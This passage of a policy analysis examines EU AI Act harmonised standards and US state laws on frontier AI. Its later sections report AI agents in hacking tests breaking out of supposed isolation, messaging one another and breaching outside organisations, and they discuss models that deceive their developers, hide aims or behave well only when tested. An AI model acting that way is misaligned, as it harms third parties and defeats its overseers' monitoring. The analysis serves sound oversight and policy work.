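| 12 | Make the system record events automatically | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | No citation reported |
| 13 and 14 | Give deployers clear instructions and let people oversee the system | prEN 18229-1 | No citation reported |
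| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18229-2 and, for cybersecurity, prEN 18282 | No citation reported |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July, cited in October |
| 43 | Show that the system conforms before selling it | A draft on conformity assessment | No citation reported |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (30 July 2026) announced EN 18286 as the first published standard supporting the Act. *Horizon Scanner* (2 December 2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, described it as the first such standard the Commission had cited.

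The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the request had to follow the Commission's proposal for the Act. In 2025 the Commission replaced that request with one based on the final text and limited to high-risk systems. The new request also requires the two bodies to report every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and civil society groups take part.

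The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the 2025 request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. This list leaves out Article 9, on risk management, which looks like a mistake because the same reply names the draft risk management standard among the main standards for meeting the request.

A more significant omission is that the drafts are written for providers' duties, not deployers'. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private firms, including banks that score borrowers, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A bank could buy a system that met every draft standard and still have no harmonised standard for its own assessment.

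### What the first cited standard is worth

EN 18286 went from public consultation to legal force in just under a year. CEN and CENELEC issued the draft on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The Commission then cited the standard through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists as applicable from 14 October.

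Article 17 requires written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and the monitoring of systems after sale, among other things. According to CMS, the draft standard turned these into controls that an organisation can carry out and an auditor can check. A provider that follows the final standard is presumed to conform to Article 17.

Following EN 18286 gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act's other articles. If a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and follows the standard perfectly, an inspector must presume that its management system is lawful. But the company still has to prove that its training data is sufficiently representative and its accuracy appropriate, and without cited standards for those requirements, it has to work out for itself how to prove this.

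Article 17 partly addresses this problem. If harmonised standards don't cover all the technical requirements, the provider's management system must specify in writing how the provider will meet the rest. But a written plan may still be poor, as the hazard analyses at Anacortes were.

CEN and CENELEC are more enthusiastic about EN 18286, to which the consumer organisation ANEC contributed. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, they promise consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and note that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A management standard can require a provider to deal with all four, but how well it must do so depends mainly on the drafts still to come.

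The missing standards lead to more outside scrutiny of biometric systems, such as face recognition. Under Article 43 as enacted, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products. A biometrics provider may do this only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise an independent body must assess the system, though without a standard it has less detailed criteria to work with.

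### The Commission's review of the drafts

In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials, from three units of its digital department and from its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. They used the checklist that outside consultants apply to other harmonised standards.

The European Commission reported three main kinds of problem without listing the clauses concerned. The examples below are invented.

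- **Detail.** A draft might tell providers to "test accuracy on suitable data". Two assessors could disagree about almost any test. But a very detailed clause might suit a hiring program and make no sense for a surgical robot, and the same standard has to serve both.
- **The relation between standards.** The risk management standard might leave the limit on bias to the bias standard, while the bias standard told providers to use whatever limit their risk management had set. A provider could follow both and never find a limit. The two fire codes at Kleen Energy failed in a similar way, since one referred power plants to another that exempted them.
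- **Structure and scope.** A standard on data might cover only the data that trains a system. Article 10 also applies to the data that developers use to test it, so the presumption would stop halfway through the article.

Reviewing the drafts early was sensible. Under the older arrangement, outside consultants often found problems that led to rejection or further revision. The Commission says the early review showed JTC 21 which gaps remained and what officials expected.

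The review may also not have been fully independent. Seven officials follow the committee's work and advise it on the law, and five of them belong to a unit that took part in the review. The Commission plans to use its own staff for the final assessment too. Officials who have spent years helping a committee may be reluctant to reject its work, though outside consultants would know less about why each clause is there. A second team that had never attended a meeting could check the assessment for this bias at little cost.

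### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Companies were already using it, and citing it might have saved the Commission time.

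The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 9 requires providers to look for risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO's other management standards, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". The effect can be good or bad, and it can be on the organisation's own plans. A delayed product launch therefore counts as a risk, even if it harms nobody's health or rights.

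A company adopts ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue its own objectives responsibly. It sets those objectives, decides how much risk to accept, and may leave out controls on the standard's reference list if it gives a reason. The management system in Article 17 of the AI Act instead exists to ensure that the provider complies with the Act. The legislature sets the objectives, and the company can't drop one because it has other priorities.

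Suppose a company's program ranks 10,000 job applicants a year. Five hundred of them have a long gap in their employment because of illness, and the program wrongly rejects 200 of those. Correcting the fault would cost €150,000 a year.

| | Calculation | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against the company | 200 people × 1 in 1,000 who sue and win × €50,000 | €10,000 |
| Fines | 1% chance of a €3 million fine | €30,000 |
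| Total expected cost to the company | | €40,000 |
| Applicants' lost earnings | 200 people × €8,000 | €1,600,000 |

A manager who considers only the company's losses would accept the risk, because correcting the fault would cost almost four times as much as leaving it. The applicants lose 40 times as much as the company expects to pay. Someone with a long illness in their past has a 40% chance of being wrongly rejected, compared with 2% across all applicants.

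Article 9 requires the provider to reduce such risks through design as far as is technically feasible, not just as far as the company's expected losses would justify. The drug pump discussed earlier raised the same problem, because a decision that cost the manufacturer little left the patient exposed to the danger.

The example slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. An organisation must also assess the consequences of its AI for individuals and society, so a careful company would probably discover the 200 rejections. Higher fines or more lawsuits would also bring the company's risk closer to the applicants'. But the organisation still decides how much weight to give the harm it finds. An auditor could issue the certificate after confirming that the organisation had made the assessment and applied its own criteria.

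The Commission's refusal therefore seems right, at least for a presumption of conformity. Earlier work on ISO/IEC 42001 still has some value. *BS EN 18286:2026*, from the British standards body BSI, points companies that have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 to a mapping between their existing system and the Act's obligations.

EN 18286 deals with the difference in purpose by tying quality to the law. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the draft means compliance. The management system therefore serves the law's rules, but how much harm those rules allow remains unsettled, because Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and gives no figure.

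### Can a standard set a pass mark for harm to rights?

Product-safety engineers list the ways a product could hurt someone, reduce the dangers and test the result against a limit. For example, they test whether a dresser stays upright under 60 pounds. The AI Act applies much of this method to fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, where harm is harder to measure and people disagree about what counts as harm.

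Supporters can point out that some of these harms are measurable. A tester can compare how often a hiring program rejects qualified women and qualified men. Article 9 already requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, so someone must choose a threshold even if the standard doesn't. If each company chooses its own, a strict company may lose business to a lax one.

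American federal guidelines from 1978 are a precedent. They generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The rule was easy to apply, but a pass mark like this can allow a large gap. If a program selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 82%, which passes, but 900 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. The guidelines used the figure as a rule of thumb for finding suspicious cases and didn't treat a pass as proof of fairness.

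The consumer federation BEUC argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that European standardisation is ill-equipped for newer challenges such as the risks AI poses to consumers. In September 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate protection of rights.

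Such a choice can be hidden in a measurement, as in this invented example of a credit-scoring system. Two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 500 | 200 |
| Applicants the system refuses | 500 | 200 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 100 | 40 |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

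The system treats the groups equally by two reasonable measures. In each group, it refuses 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it refuses would have defaulted. But it is four times as likely to refuse a reliable borrower in group A as one in group B.

If the groups default at different rates and the system makes mistakes, equal results on the first two measures force unequal results on the third, however well the system is programmed. A committee that writes "error rates shall be equal" has to specify which error rate, and that choice determines who bears the mistakes.

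Supporters reasonably reply that ordinary safety limits also contain value judgements, and nobody rejects stability tests for furniture on that basis. A stability test designed for children of up to 60 pounds leaves some danger to heavier ones. The American legal test of whether a standard "adequately" reduces injuries allows some injuries to remain.

Despite that reply, rights differ in one respect. A court hearing a discrimination claim looks at why this person was treated as they were and whether the treatment was justified. A defendant can't answer the claim by showing a low average error rate or a benefit to other applicants. The same error rate may be lawful for one use and unlawful for another, because the justification differs.

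Standards seem better suited to specifying which groups a provider must test separately, how large the samples must be and which error rates it must publish. They can also set a minimum that every system must meet, without exception. But the choice between competing error rates is political, and elected legislators should make it or at least approve it openly. A pass should count as evidence about the system, but a rejected applicant should still be free to prove discrimination. The Court's reasoning in *James Elliott* lends some support to this, since the presumption for the crushed rock didn't decide the separate claim under sales law.

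### Later dates and older systems

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late harmonised standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

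The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. The timetable is tight. EN 18286 took 349 days to go from consultation draft to legal effect. At the same pace, another draft would have to go out for consultation by about 18 December 2026 to give a presumption of conformity when the Annex III rules begin, and companies would still have no time to prepare.

The delay also means more systems may never have to comply. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500 notes that the recitals apply this test to each type and model, which suggests a company could keep selling new copies of an unchanged older model.

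If one hiring program launches in November 2027 and an identical one in January 2028, only the second must meet the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy and oversight, although both may reject the same people for the same reasons. Discrimination and data protection law apply to both, but an applicant rejected by the first would have to rely on those laws without the records and tests that the Act requires. The American ban on inclined sleepers avoided this kind of gap by applying regardless of the date of manufacture.

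The answer depends on what "significantly" means. Suppose the owner of the first program retrains it every month on new applications. One assessor might call this maintenance because the program's structure stays the same, while another might call it a new design after a year because the program now ranks people differently. The two-assessor test would quickly expose this disagreement.

The case for giving older systems extra time is stronger than the case for exempting them permanently. A provider may be unable to reconstruct how it collected its data years ago, and a sudden duty to comply could force useful systems off the market. The EU gave extra time to systems meant for public authorities, which must eventually comply even if nobody changes them. The original Act set their deadline at August 2030.

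### When the Commission may write the rules itself

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption as a harmonised standard. Under the text enacted in 2024, it must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

1. No standards body accepted the request.
2. The standard is late.
3. The standard doesn't comply with the request.
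4. The standard "insufficiently" addresses fundamental rights concerns.

The fourth ground is unusual because it lets the Commission adopt common specifications in response to a particular coverage gap. But the Commission can use it only if the Official Journal does not already cite a harmonised standard for the requirement and none is expected within a reasonable time. A weak standard that had already been cited would apparently block common specifications until the Commission withdrew the citation. The power is therefore most useful before citation, when officials may have seen little evidence of how the standard works.

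In February 2026, the European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications. It was worried about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but it preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

Guidance would be quicker, and the Commission could correct it easily. But it wouldn't give providers a presumption of conformity, so a small company that followed it would still have to defend its own methods. Common specifications would give that presumption, but the Commission would need to find the engineering knowledge it currently gets from the committee. A reasonable compromise would be to prepare specifications for the few requirements where the draft standards are weakest, and adopt them only if the standards fail. Otherwise, the Commission may have the power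 to adopt specifications in 2027 but have none ready.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

The choices described above are why Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know who sits on JTC 21. After its complaint, the European Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including the results of the draft reviews and a list of committee members with their affiliations. She also found it hard to reconcile recent case law with the Commission's claim that it wasn't responsible for the process or its outcome.

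Corporate Europe Observatory claims that large technology companies are overrepresented. In response, the Commission cites a questionnaire that the committee's own group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

That finding depends heavily on how independent experts are counted. An independent expert may be a retired engineer with no clients or a consultant whose largest client sells AI. For example, if 52 of 100 experts are counted as outside industry, but 12 of them are independents who work mainly for AI companies, industry's share rises from 48% to 60%. This is why the complainant wants consultants to name their clients. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter.

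The Commission has better evidence that other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS seems only to monitor the work. An organisation that leads a group can influence its agenda, but it still needs volunteers with time to draft.

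Outsiders can't easily check any of this. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) said the membership list and minutes were on a platform open to committee members, and that data protection and copyright prevented wider release. Anyone interested could try to join through a national standards body. Seven months later, its digital department refused a request for the documents, saying it didn't hold records of the experts' affiliations or receive the minutes directly.

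Both statements may be true, but they are in tension. Five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to the committee's folders and presumably read the minutes. But they couldn't have looked up an expert's employer there, because the platform doesn't list employers. The argument about affiliations is therefore stronger than the one about minutes.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude people who work for AI providers and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a good objection to adopting the rules in full, but not to requiring disclosure alone, because a company's engineer could name their employer and keep drafting.

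In April 2026 Anjinho acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the committee and tried to include other groups. She set out her remaining concerns about transparency in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but it hadn't decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

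The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She can't compel the Commission to do as she asks. The first standard, EN 18286, had already been in legal force for six weeks, so more openness would come too late for it but could still help outsiders examine the drafts on risk, data and accuracy.

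## Which hazards of general-purpose AI models do the cited standards leave uncovered?

The European draft standards on risk, data and accuracy are for high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products, fall under a different part of the AI Act. Several American states have their own AI laws, some aimed at the largest general-purpose models.

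Most of these laws mention standards or good practice without naming a document that sets a limit, so the developer writes most of the detail. This leaves three kinds of hazard poorly covered: harm done while a model is still being tested, damage below a very high threshold, and dangerous tendencies that don't show up in tests.

### What each law refers to

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. No harmonised standard explains how to meet these requirements. Until one does, a provider may rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

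The code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory writes its own safety framework, decides how much risk is acceptable and justifies that decision to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. Following the code helps a provider show that it complies with the Act, but only following harmonised standards gives it a presumption of conformity.

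California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

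The statute names no standard and doesn't define industry consensus. The term could mean a practice followed by every large developer, by most of them, or by the members of one trade body. The word "approaches" weakens the clause further. A developer that wrote "we review published standards every year and adopt those we find useful" would arguably have described its approach, even if it adopted none. OSHA doesn't define "good engineering practices" either, but that phrase at least refers inspectors to a large body of published codes.

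SB 53 does enforce the developer's own promises. A large developer must follow its framework, may not make materially false statements about doing so, and faces a civil penalty if it breaks the law. This gives it a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises to isolate every dangerous test from the internet and fails once, while another promises "appropriate precautions" and never isolates any. Only the first has clearly broken its framework. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this incentive, because journalists, customers and rivals can compare them.

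An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but legislators removed the requirement.

Illinois's SB 315 largely follows California's law but adds annual audits. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. As of 1 July 2026, the Illinois legislature had passed the bill and Governor Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

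The Illinois bill tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but AI auditors probably don't. The same analysis quotes a letter in which four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards for audit procedures. The groups were opposing another auditing bill, so they had a reason to stress the problem. If the groups are right, though, auditors will have to invent the standards that the Illinois bill tells them to follow.

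California has begun to deal with the auditors. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026:

- AB 1405 requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.
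- SB 813 requires the state to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The state must consider existing standards when it writes the criteria, but the act names none.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as the first framework of its kind in the United States. The assessments are optional, since the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. Nobody is liable solely for failing to meet a standard under the act. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

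This effect is much weaker than the one the bill's author first proposed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version that would have given a developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. An injured person would have had to overcome a certificate based on standards that nobody had yet written. Dropping the presumption was sensible because a court can now weigh an audit according to its quality.

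Texas and Colorado tied legal protection to named documents. The main one is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that sorts an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement, the generative AI profile, lists risks such as false output and help with weapons, and suggests actions for each. Neither document sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

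The Texas act, in force since January 2026, protects a defendant that finds its own violation through an internal review if it also substantially complies with the NIST profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's act, as passed in 2024, gave a defence to a company that discovered and corrected a violation and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. The act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for Article 17. In 2025 legislators delayed the act's start until 30 June 2026.

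Both defences have a sensible purpose, because a company that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to look for its own mistakes. Their weakness is that two companies can follow the NIST framework equally well while accepting very different amounts of risk.

| Law | Outside standard | What following it proves |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The code of practice, until a harmonised standard exists | Helps to show compliance, without a presumption |
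| California SB 53 | None named | Nothing by itself; the developer must keep to its own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Generally accepted" auditing standards, none named | The auditor followed accepted practice, if there is any |
| California SB 813 | None named; the state is to identify some | Evidence in a lawsuit, which a court may outweigh |
| California AB 1405 | None named; the act sets its own rules for auditors | The auditor followed the state's rules on independence |
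| Texas act | NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | One part of a defence |
| Colorado act, as passed in 2024 | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | One part of a defence |

### The energy-data inquiry

A document that helps prove compliance can require less than the law does. In 2026 the European Ombudsman was investigating possible gaps between the AI Act and the code of practice, including on reporting energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times.

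The Act requires a provider's technical documentation to give the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and doesn't limit this to training. The code's documentation form asks for the energy used in training, but for the model's later use it asks for an amount of computation measured on a benchmark rather than energy.

The difference could be large. A hypothetical model that used 50 gigawatt-hours in training and then 1 gigawatt-hour a week answering questions for two years would use 154 gigawatt-hours in total. Training would account for about a third of that, so the provider could complete the form and leave out two-thirds of the energy. The code's supporters could answer that a provider can't predict how much people will use a model, and that officials can make their own estimate from the amount of computation. That is reasonable for a forecast, but after a year of use the provider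 or its data centre should have real figures.

### Two tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a series of actions on a computer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been able to exchange messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

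In both cases the harm happened during evaluation, which safety frameworks call for developers to do. The table applies three of the earlier questions to these events: whether the instrument bound the developer at that stage, named the hazard, and required a measure that would have limited the harm.

| Instrument | Binding before release? | Hazard named? | Limiting measure required? |
|---|---|---|---|
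| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories' models meant for the EU market | Yes, as cyberattacks and loss of control | In part |
| California SB 53 | In part, through its rules on internal use | Only above a very high level of harm | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not yet law | Much as in California | An audit of compliance |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not yet law, and audits are optional | No | No |
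| Texas and Colorado acts | No relevant duty | No | No |

Of the cited standards, the code of practice comes closest to covering this hazard. It tells signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and both companies had agreed to assess the risk of cyberattacks. It also calls for models to be kept in isolated environments, but this is meant to stop a model from copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems, whereas the danger here was to other people's computers. A signatory could secure the parameters thoroughly and still leave a test connected to the internet. The general duty to reduce systemic risk might cover that omission if an official decided that a breach of this size was "systemic". The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, after both sets of breaches.

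SB 53 covers events like these, but only if they are larger. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. However, the risk must be that a single incident will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer's framework must address the possibility of an attack on that scale, but need not address one that would cost three companies $5 million each.

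SB 53 also leaves unclear whether testing a model counts as using it. A developer must publish its report on a new model when it "deploys" the model, and giving a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The framework must cover "internal use", and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use, but the statute doesn't define the term. One assessor could count a test on the company's own servers as internal use, while another could say that the term means putting the model to work, for example writing the company's software, and that a test comes before use.

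The rules on reporting incidents leave more out. A developer must tell the state within 15 days about any of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone obtains, changes or steals a model's parameters, and a person dies or is injured.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

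Nobody is known to have been hurt in either case, so the first and third don't apply, and the damage appears far too small for the second. The fourth might apply to the OpenAI agents, depending on whether they deceived the company or merely used a channel that nobody was watching. The fourth excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but a test of hacking skills is not obviously a test of deception. The code of practice is stricter, making a serious cybersecurity breach reportable within five days even if nobody is hurt.

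High reporting thresholds keep a state office from reading thousands of reports about minor faults, and they limit the burden on developers. But near misses are often the best warning of a disaster. A law that collected reports only after a death or injury would have missed the two gas-blow accidents that preceded the Kleen Energy explosion.

Californian verifiers may not look at testing either. SB 813 directs the state to consider whether a verifier can assess an AI system or model "in operation". A model being tested before release is arguably not in operation yet, much as the Kleen Energy plant was not yet operating when its workers cleaned the pipes. The Texas act mainly prohibits deliberate abuses, such as building AI to encourage crime, and the Colorado act concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Neither would have made an accidental break-in a violation, so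 their safe harbours are irrelevant in these cases.

The missing requirement could combine two measures that computer security specialists have used for decades. Before a developer tests a model's hacking skills, someone other than the test's author would have to confirm that the test can't reach outside computers. During the test, any unexpected outside connection would have to stop it automatically. The first measure addresses the misconfiguration that Anthropic described. It might not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents were supposed to be isolated already, and the automatic stop would have mattered more there.

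### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Even a clear requirement would need someone to check it. Confirming that a model has no hidden aims is much harder than confirming that a test environment has no internet connection, which is fairly easy. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that outside evaluators don't have the access they would need to rule out hidden aims.

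Most evaluators give a model tasks and study its answers. This works well for showing that a model can do something, or for measuring bias on a fixed set of questions. It is harder to show that a model lacks a harmful behavior this way, because a model that behaves well only when it is being tested produces the same results as one that always behaves well.

How much a test for hidden aims reveals depends on how well models conceal them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim. If all 50 conceal it perfectly, all 1,000 pass the test, and the chance that a passing model has a hidden aim is still 5%. If the test catches 40% of the 50, then 30 of the 980 models that pass have a hidden aim, or about 3%. Passing is then some evidence that a model has no hidden aim, but far less than a regulator would want before accepting that the danger is absent.

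Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary guidelines and one vetoed bill. For each, they identified what the developer has to show, what would have to be true inside the model for that to mean anything, and what evidence the instrument accepts. They then judged whether an independent evaluator could confirm the claim with the access routinely available under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

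| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Evaluators can routinely check the claim | None in full; Singapore's AI Verify in part |
| Amber | Evaluators could check it in part, with controlled access to the model | Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU code of practice, both NIST documents |
| Red | Checking it takes access that evaluators don't routinely have | SB 53, and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems |

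Singapore's toolkit rates best because its claims are modest. It tests properties such as bias and resistance to specified inputs, and outsiders can repeat the tests.

The ratings are less solid than the argument behind them. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text, and they acknowledge that the ratings partly reflect a judgement about what evaluators should be able to obtain. SB 53 is rated red and Article 55 amber, although both have the same entry for the type of evidence accepted. The red rating assumes that SB 53 requires developers to establish the absence of hidden objectives. The statute requires them to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and it doesn't mention hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although it does.

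Even so, a developer can publish an honest summary of its tests and comply fully with SB 53, yet leave readers unable to tell whether its model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu draw this distinction between satisfying a law and verifying a claim, and it is the most useful part of their paper. At Anacortes, completing a hazard analysis was likewise different from having a sound heat exchanger.

Their remedy is to look inside the model. A *linear probe* is a simple statistical classifier trained on a model's internal activity to recognise, for example, when the model is being deceptive. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The share of flagged answers that are actually deceptive depends on how common deception is. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, the probe catches 95 to 99 of them but also flags 999 honest ones, so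 only about 9% of the flagged answers are deceptive. The probe would then be useful for choosing answers to study more closely, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that a model had been deceptive.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial with three kinds of internal evidence:

- A probe that recognises the relevant property.
- An experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.
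- A comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An outside evaluator would repeat all three in a sealed computing environment to protect the developer's secrets. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the evaluator would publish the result even if the evidence failed.

They expect this to work today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, at least for probes and small experiments. The sealed environments are not yet practical for models above about 405 billion parameters. These laws target the largest developers' models, and the method is weakest for those models.

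The objection they take most seriously is that internal evidence could also give false assurance. A developer might train a model to produce the pattern a probe is designed to detect, without that pattern controlling what the model does. Using three methods makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. If the trial fails, they think lawmakers should ask developers to prove less. The law would then reflect more accurately what developers can prove, but the models wouldn't be safer, and lawmakers might prefer to restrict how developers use a model whose safety nobody can verify.

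### Whether to write standards now or wait

An early standard can turn weak practice into law, as nearly happened with inclined sleepers in 2017. Committees writing AI standards have even less time to learn. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, points out that when OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. Later models showed dangerous capabilities that the framework didn't include, such as scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend). A standard copied from that framework would have omitted them too, and might have gone uncorrected for years.

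Developers once argued for patience. The Californian analysis quotes Anthropic's view in 2024 that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", and that the way to learn was to try out a testing regime. In 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce defended the slow route when it objected to a version of SB 813 that had a seven-member commission write the standards, arguing that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The final act drops the commission and requires the state to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

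The drawback of waiting is that developers keep deciding what is adequate. SB 53 leaves each company to define the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. Pistillo argues that such thresholds are often too vague to trigger anything, citing OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Two careful people could disagree about whether a model had provided such assistance.

He proposes that standards bodies break each dangerous capability into the simpler skills a model would need first. To scheme, for instance, a model would presumably have to recognise that its aims differ from its developer's. Evaluators could test for these simpler skills, and laws could incorporate the list of skills by reference. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would produce the first version. This would be quick, but it would let the companies choose the skills before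 anyone else joined the discussion.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that agencies should have the power to start formal standard-setting and to hold companies to the resulting standards. The group notes that, according to its own text, SB 53 may become out of date. The act requires an annual report on the subject but leaves any change to the legislature.

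Opinion has moved towards acting sooner. By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with power to block a release, modelled on aircraft regulation. Under a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, licensed verifiers would check large developers twice a year. Both proposals still depend on deciding what the testers should measure, a question Anthropic raised in 2024.

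The two incidents of 2026 show that some rules could be written now, because isolating a dangerous test and reporting a breach are familiar problems with known solutions. Experts still disagree about how to detect a hidden aim, or how much help with a weapon is too much. For those hazards, a legislature could adopt a standard that expires after a year or two unless a public agency renews it, so that a committee's early guess would not remain law by default. The agency would need staff who understand the subject. Without them, it would either let good rules lapse or renew bad ones without reviewing them.
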